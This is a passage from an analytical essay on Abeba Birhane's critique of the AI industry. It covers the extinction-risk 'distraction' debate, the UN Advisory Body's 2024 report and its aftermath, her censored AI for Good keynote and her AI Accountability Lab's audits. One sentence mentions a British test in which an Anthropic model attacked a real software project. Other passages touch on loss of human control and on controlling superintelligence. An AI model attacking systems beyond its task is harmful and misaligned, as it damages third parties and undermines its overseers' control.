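Her moral objection is about whose losses count. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Birhane argued that technology companies seek the same kind of control as colonial powers did, but through digital infrastructure instead of force. In the WIRED interview she said that nobody in Silicon Valley "stays up worrying about the unbanked Black women" in rural Timbuktu, although companies sell their products there as help. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), a summary of one of her talks, gives algorithms that allocate welfare as her main example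 of systems that harm marginalised people wherever they are used. She also pointed to companies that sold products as "AI-powered" while people did the work out of sight. Some workers in low-income countries do such work, labelling traumatising content for as little as $10 a day, according to Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023).

Her best evidence about the field's priorities is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), which she wrote with Pratyusha Kalluri and others. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and marked, line by line, each passage in which researchers justified their project or praised some feature of it. They identified 59 values in these passages. The most common were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence,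 efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent in 2018 and 2019.

Birhane told the Associated Press she often heard from machine-learning researchers that their field is neutral mathematics. The count refutes that idea. It is weaker evidence about what researchers privately care about, since a paper on a faster training method may omit social questions because reviewers don't expect them. The count is also dated in one respect, because NeurIPS began asking for statements on broader impact in 2020, after the last of the sampled papers.

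The study found that researchers discussed possible harm in one paper out of 100. They are neglecting extinction as well as discrimination, so people concerned about either present or future harms could cite the figure. Birhane's remedy is to change who sets the goals. She told C/Change about a Māori project in New Zealand that recorded more than 300 hours of speech from elders to build language tools for younger people, and kept the recordings from corporations.

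### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Critics of the extinction statement often said it drew attention away from what AI was already doing. Birhane made this kind of argument most fully about robot rights, which she and van Dijk called a "first world" problem that people debated at the expense of bias, exploited labour and lost privacy. By 2024 she was extending it to other worries about AI. The slides for her March 5 talk *AI For Good* (Birhane, 2024) include a heading that begins "Over-hyped and misleading" and puts "concern" in quotation marks.

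Whether one worry crowds out another is a question of fact, and several kinds of evidence from 2023 bear on it:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk.
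- **Searches.** In Google data from January 2022 onwards, allowing for interest in AI generally, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 for copyright. For most other topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Followers.** Well-known critics of present harms, among them Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction coverage as before it.
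- **Money.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** People who campaign on habitat loss do sometimes complain that climate change takes all the attention. This parallel gives the distraction claim a little support.

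None of this is strong evidence. Interpreting the search figures this way assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of interest, and foundations can take a year or more to change their plans. Still, if talk of extinction had been taking money or attention from other causes in 2023, one would expect to see it in the grants or the searches, and there is little sign of it in either.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi then tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about that threat but no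 less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle whether the claim holds for a minister's schedule or a summit's agenda, where time is fixed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September 2023. Yet the EU's AI Act, which passed the following year, has detailed rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing.

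### Whether it serves the companies

Birhane has long been suspicious of what companies gain from large claims about AI's benefits or dangers. In a 2025 blog post, *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she asked whether "AI for Good" was good for "laundering accountability". OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gave people reason to ask something similar about warnings of extinction. Three weeks after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction risk, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, in particular to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the high-risk category. In July OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved the team within a year.

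A company can talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on its present products. But many who signed the statement had no product to protect, and Hinton had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. The pause requested in the March letter would have cost the leading companies money. Dismissing the risk can also suit a company. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, one of the firms Birhane criticises, made the distraction argument himself when he warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Motives on either side are little evidence of how large the risk is, but they are a good reason for the "very strong, enforceable regulation" that Birhane demanded in the Associated Press interview, since she had "zero confidence" that companies would act on her recommendations unprompted.

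### The longtermist's answer

Birhane has asked researchers to start with the people technology harms most. She has also complained that universities overlook these people, according to the Mozilla Foundation's profile of her. Longtermists reply that they also speak for people without power. Someone born in 500 years has no vote or lobby now, and they think that person matters as much as someone alive today. When they talk about lost "potential", they mean the lives that people would have had.

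They also say that people can choose where to work without ranking whose suffering matters. Far fewer people work on preventing extinction than on poverty or climate change, so one more person may achieve more by working on extinction. Some of the starkest quotations also omit a condition. Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four begins "for standard utilitarians", and he was working out what follows from their view.

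This answers the charge of callousness better than it answers doubts about the arithmetic. The calculation above works only if somebody knows that a project lowers the risk by one in a million, rather than doing nothing or raising it, and nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of an event that happens at most once. Because that change is multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, a guess in the sixth decimal place determines the result. Birhane's warning about people who "mistake the model for reality" was about models of living people, though it would also be a natural way to introduce this objection. Those who doubt the arithmetic can still take extinction seriously for the sake of the 8 billion people already alive, and then the disagreement is about how likely extinction is.

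### The Vatican declaration

In September 2025 Birhane and Hinton were both in a group of experts that met at the Vatican and issued a declaration on AI, *Fraternity in the Age of AI*. Under its red lines, AI systems must not make life-and-death decisions, and nobody should grant them legal personhood or rights. No one should monopolise the benefits of AI, and developers must keep its energy, water and mineral use within responsible limits. Another clause opposes developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public consents.

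The clause on personhood matches what Birhane had argued with van Dijk since 2020, and those on monopoly and natural resources are close to her criticism of the industry. The clause on superintelligence addresses Hinton's fear, but someone who thinks superintelligence is mostly marketing can still agree that companies shouldn't race to build it. Her membership of the group is therefore poor evidence that she had adopted his view of the danger. Her talk that November, two months after the meeting, was about AI systems that did not work as promised.

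## The UN Advisory Body and the Trinity College Dublin lab, 2023 to 2026

On October 26, 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence that included Birhane. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, served in a personal capacity, and could make only non-binding recommendations. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) gave the number of members as 32, out of 1,800 nominations, while Trinity College Dublin gave it as 38. According to Science Foundation Ireland's *Abeba Birhane appointed to UN's new AI Advisory Body* (2023), the body was due to make preliminary recommendations by the end of the year and final ones by the summer of 2024.

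Trinity's notice quotes both Guterres and Birhane, who emphasise different things. Guterres called AI's potential for good "difficult even to grasp". Leaving "doomsday scenarios" aside, he warned that malicious use could threaten democracy. Birhane said that people who talk about AI nearly always overemphasise "abstract potential and future benefits" and play down or ignore the harm it already does. She said that a handful of corporations benefit, while people at the margins of society often bear the harm. She promised to do her best to keep these concerns in the discussion.

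### Her concerns and the 2024 report

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report carries a notice that the text "represents a majority consensus" and that members are not expected to endorse every point. An outsider therefore can't tell which passages Birhane wrote, supported or opposed, but can compare the text with what she has said elsewhere. For instance, the report lists "technosolutionism" among the economic risks of AI, and Birhane used the same word in the title of a keynote the following year. But critics of technology use the word often, and the Advisory Body had also consulted more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions.

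On long-term risk, the Advisory Body came close to Birhane's position but did not adopt her reasons. It mentioned extinction as the darkest future people described in its consultations, said it did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and chose to focus on "near-term opportunities and risks". It also kept the interim report's idea of starting with vulnerable people instead of a list of dangers. Policymakers would ask who is at risk, where, and who should answer for it. Birhane has long asked researchers to start with vulnerable people too.

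A poll that the UN commissioned for the final report seems to support this order of priorities. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how worried they were that various harms would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. The shares who were concerned or very concerned were:

- 78 percent for damage to the reliability of information
- 75 percent for the use of AI by states in armed conflict
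- 74 percent for inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power
- 67 percent for discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups
- fewer than half for AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, which included loss of human control

The 18-month window largely explains the last result, since most people who fear losing control of AI expect it to happen later. The window closed in November 2025, eight months before the British test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. The UN also drew up the list of experts from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, so they were not a random sample.

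The Advisory Body considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. It wrote that stronger powers, such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, might be needed if the risks became more acute. Birhane and the final report both concentrate on the near term, but she thinks the harm already justifies enforcement.

Birhane and the Advisory Body differ more on data. The Advisory Body was mainly worried about missing data. Large parts of the world have little of it, and models trained without their languages and cultures may be biased and of little use there. The Advisory Body proposed a global framework with common standards for recording where training data come from and how developers use them, along with data trusts and marketplaces for anonymised data. Records of origin would have saved the auditors of Tiny Images and LAION much work. But the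 framework "would not create new data-related rights", so the people in a photograph would gain no new power to refuse its use. Birhane and Prabhu had mainly demanded that power in their 2020 audit, where they also rejected anonymity as a defence. The Advisory Body did want people to receive fair compensation for their data. In her 2025 keynote, Birhane said that more representative data would still leave many problems unsolved unless somebody also tackled the "extractive nature of the business".

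In its final report, the Advisory Body wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified" and that accountability is often absent. It hoped for many small and medium-sized models instead of ever larger ones from ever fewer companies, which is close to what Birhane wants. Its remedies were milder than its criticism. Technology companies would help to set standards, take part in policy talks and contribute to a fund, and states would voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The Advisory Body recognized the danger of involving outside interests and wrote that institutions should do so "without being captured by them", but none of its seven recommendations would let the UN compel a company to do anything.

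The advisory body's best evidence concerned the exclusion of poorer countries. It counted which countries had joined each of seven prominent international agreements and initiatives on AI from outside the UN, such as the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries, all rich, had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries and none of the 29 in the UN's group of Western and allied states. The count shows which governments took part, which matters for Birhane's complaint that companies and governments in rich countries decide how AI will work elsewhere. It doesn't measure whether the agreements did any good, so a country may not have lost much by not joining.

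### What the UN did with the advice

The seven recommendations were for an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and shared computing, a global fund, the data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The panel and the dialogue now exist.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The Advisory Body had modelled its proposal partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments without telling them what to do. The Advisory Body wanted volunteers from many disciplines to publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, a digest every three months on uses that serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new dangers appear.

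The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026), it brought together governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, put attendance at more than 160 countries. That partly addresses the exclusion the Advisory Body had counted, though sending a delegation to a two-day meeting is much easier than influencing what happens afterwards.

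On November 23, 2026, the UN held a Special Summit in Barbados on AI safety, the subject that the Advisory Body had left for later. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Ranne had an interest in presenting a Finnish initiative as a success. According to the Finnish ministry, the summit's main message was that AI should be "human-centric and well-governed" and that countries should share its benefits more evenly, which is consistent with the Advisory Body's views in 2024.

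### The AI for Good keynote

The Advisory Body had suggested using existing meetings, including the AI for Good summit, for wider discussion with companies and civil society. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, holds the summit in Geneva. Birhane gave a keynote there on July 8, 2025, titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". In an interview published two days later, *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), she said the organisers had made her cut her slides.

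Her fullest account is a post on her lab's website. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she had sent the organisers an abstract more than a month ahead and the slides a week ahead. About two hours before the talk, they told her to change the slides or have an informal on-stage conversation without them. She went through the slides with them one by one, removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide about Meta illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide that said "No AI for War Crimes" above the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi that the organisers said she could not speak unless she removed the image or added hundreds of other logos, so that it no longer singled out those five. Another speaker who was there suggested talking to *The New York Times*.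 The organisers gave way about ten minutes after telling her to withdraw, and she showed the slide.

The central claim is well supported. Birhane posted both the original slides and the cut version, and her two accounts agree on the main points. The ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology. Coda Story printed the reply and noted that the agency did not deny demanding cuts. Jefford (2025) also covered the complaint that week in the Geneva newsletter *Daily Brief*, but relied on an interview with Birhane and so adds little evidence. Birhane is the only source for the details of the negotiation, and she says she is guessing about the effect of the newspaper remark.

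Why the organisers did it is harder to say. Birhane concluded that the ITU was protecting big technology companies and its sponsors. However, a UN agency that answers to governments on every side of the Gaza war has diplomatic reasons to avoid the word "genocide", whoever sponsors its summit. The offer to let her keep the slide if she added hundreds of logos fits her explanation better, since it would have left the message about war crimes in place and only stopped it from pointing at particular companies. (Fear of a lawsuit would explain it too.)

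She also counted the speakers on the main stage and found that 37 of the 82 came from industry, the largest group but not a majority. The shortage of independent critics is more striking than the number of executives, since only five speakers came from universities and three from civil society organisations.

In the talk, which Digital Watch transcribed without its opening minutes, Birhane gave an example that challenges the hope of fixing biased software with better engineering. After more than a decade of scandal over welfare algorithms in the Netherlands, Amsterdam built Smart Check, an algorithm to assess people's eligibility for benefits. The developers used only 15 criteria and left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes. The city published information about the design and asked outsiders to criticise it. Birhane said "they did everything right", but the city still had to halt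 the project.

She took this to show that using existing AI on deep social problems is like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace". Smart Check is good evidence that removing sensitive details from the data is not enough, but because it is one project in one city, it is weaker evidence that no such system could ever work. One could also call it a success for the scrutiny Birhane asks for, since Amsterdam tested the algorithm publicly and dropped it when it fell short.

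Birhane also described a study of what developers had removed when they cleaned a huge text dataset. Their filter had removed terms used by racial minorities and by gay and transgender people at a higher rate than terms used by people of European descent. This complicates her earlier work on the LAION audits, in which she and her colleagues had criticised filters for letting too much through. A stricter filter would catch more hateful captions, but it might also delete more of what minorities write about themselves, and counting only the remaining hateful material would not reveal that loss.

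Birhane closed her talk by demanding that the UN and its members end partnerships with technology companies whose government customers, she said, were enabling war crimes. She also wanted regulators to treat large cloud services as "dual use", a category for technology with both civilian and military purposes. She asked the summit's organizers to judge it by how much room they made for criticism rather than by the number of visitors, chief executives or new apps. She told Goudarzi that she didn't expect another invitation. She later gave the uncut talk at MozFest, Mozilla's festival, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

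### Why audits often change nothing

By the time of the keynote, Birhane had her own research group, the AI Accountability Lab. Its programme takes up a problem she and several colleagues had examined in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024). They wrote that audits had become popular in AI as an "aspirational accountability measure" and reviewed how audits work in practice, including many done outside universities.

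Some of those audits had serious consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), which summarises the review, gives the example of Britain's Information Commissioner, who fined TikTok for misusing children's data. But Birhane and her colleagues warned that an audit can fail or do harm. Auditors may measure a system carefully without deciding why they are assessing it or what they want to happen next. An audit can also strengthen whoever already has the most power. A company can use one to look accountable while changing nothing, which they call "audit-washing".

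Birhane's own record fits this analysis. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it without being obliged to. LAION kept its datasets online after her audits and took them down only after the Stanford report on child abuse images, which are illegal to possess. Unlike the British commissioner, Birhane and her co-authors could not impose a fine. They could only publish and hope that embarrassment or a legal duty would lead somebody to act.

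### The AI Accountability Lab

The lab opened at Trinity College Dublin in November 2024 with just under €1.5 million from the AI Collaborative (an initiative of the Omidyar Group), Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. In its launch announcement, Trinity said the lab would audit AI systems already in use, particularly those used on vulnerable groups, and study whether companies were capturing the regulatory process. As one example of such a system, the college cited a British algorithm for allocating donor livers, under which patients younger than 45 seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were.

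The AI Accountability Lab's website lists "challenge and dismantle harmful technologies" among its goals. A goal like that can make people suspect that the lab knows its conclusions in advance. Letting others check the work is the best answer, and the lab has published data and code for some of its studies.

One of the 2026 studies concerns AI companions, apps that simulate a friend or lover. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), including Birhane, annotated by hand what a user encounters in the five most popular apps. They looked for features that encourage people to feel they are in a relationship with the software, or that may manipulate them. All five apps had very human-like designs and substantial "dark patterns", design tricks that push users to act in the company's interest, in this case by spending more money and staying longer. Erotic content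 was common, as were game features such as levels to unlock.

This method works well for studying what the companies built, because a researcher can see a paywall or a level on the screen without access to the company's code. But annotating an app does not show how it affects users, such as whether they become lonelier or poorer or simply enjoy themselves. To learn that, researchers would have to follow users over time.

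Another of the lab's projects concerns training data, the subject of Birhane's first audits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit, of the lab, worked with Maximilian Gahntz on a framework for judging the quality of these summaries. They also put an analysis of published summaries online, with an accompanying article titled *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. With a good summary, Prabhu and Birhane could have learned where the pictures in a closed dataset such as Google's JFT-300M came from, but they still could not have counted slurs or found voyeuristic photographs in it.

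Birhane was also the first author of *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), on industry interference in regulation and governments' role in it. The paper takes up a theme from the launch. The lab has also won a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to develop a way of auditing that combines computational methods with theories of justice and existing regulations. This would address the complaint in the "Broken Bus" review that auditors often measure a system without a clear goal.

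### Advice to Ireland and the EU

Birhane joined Ireland's AI Advisory Council when the government set it up in January 2024. Its members are volunteers who speak for themselves and not for their employers, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*. The 14 original members included a lawyer from OpenAI and a policy director from Amazon Web Services. The department's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* shows that Birhane was still a member after the government changed the membership that November.

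According to the Government of Ireland's summary, the council's report to ministers covered, among other subjects, AI in the creative industries and the "responsible use" of facial recognition in public services. That phrase assumes the technology can be used responsibly, a more accommodating starting point than her lab's talk of dismantling. As with the UN report, her membership does not show which parts of the advice she supported.

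In February 2026, she gave evidence on her own behalf to the Irish parliament's committee on AI. The Irish Times' *AI-produced material online threatens to ‘erode the foundations of democratic life’* (2026) reports that she called generative AI a "societal disaster" and asked for "not just regulation, but active enforcement". Her main example was the fake Catherine Connolly video. Connolly won the presidency, so the video did not decide the result, but a similar one might in a closer race. The case for enforcement doesn't depend on that example. At the same meeting, Ella Jakubowska of the campaign group European Digital Rights said that amendments proposed in late 2025 would turn the AI Act into "a piece of self-regulation". The amendments would also delay some of the act's rules.

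In June 2026 Birhane joined the AI Act Advisory Forum as one of three members from Ireland, according to ADAPT Centre's *Trinity College Dublin & ADAPT’s Dr Abeba Birhane Elected* (2026), which described her time on the Irish council as over. The Forum advises the European Commission and the AI Board on carrying out the Act. Like the UN body, it can only advise, but the Act is binding on companies.
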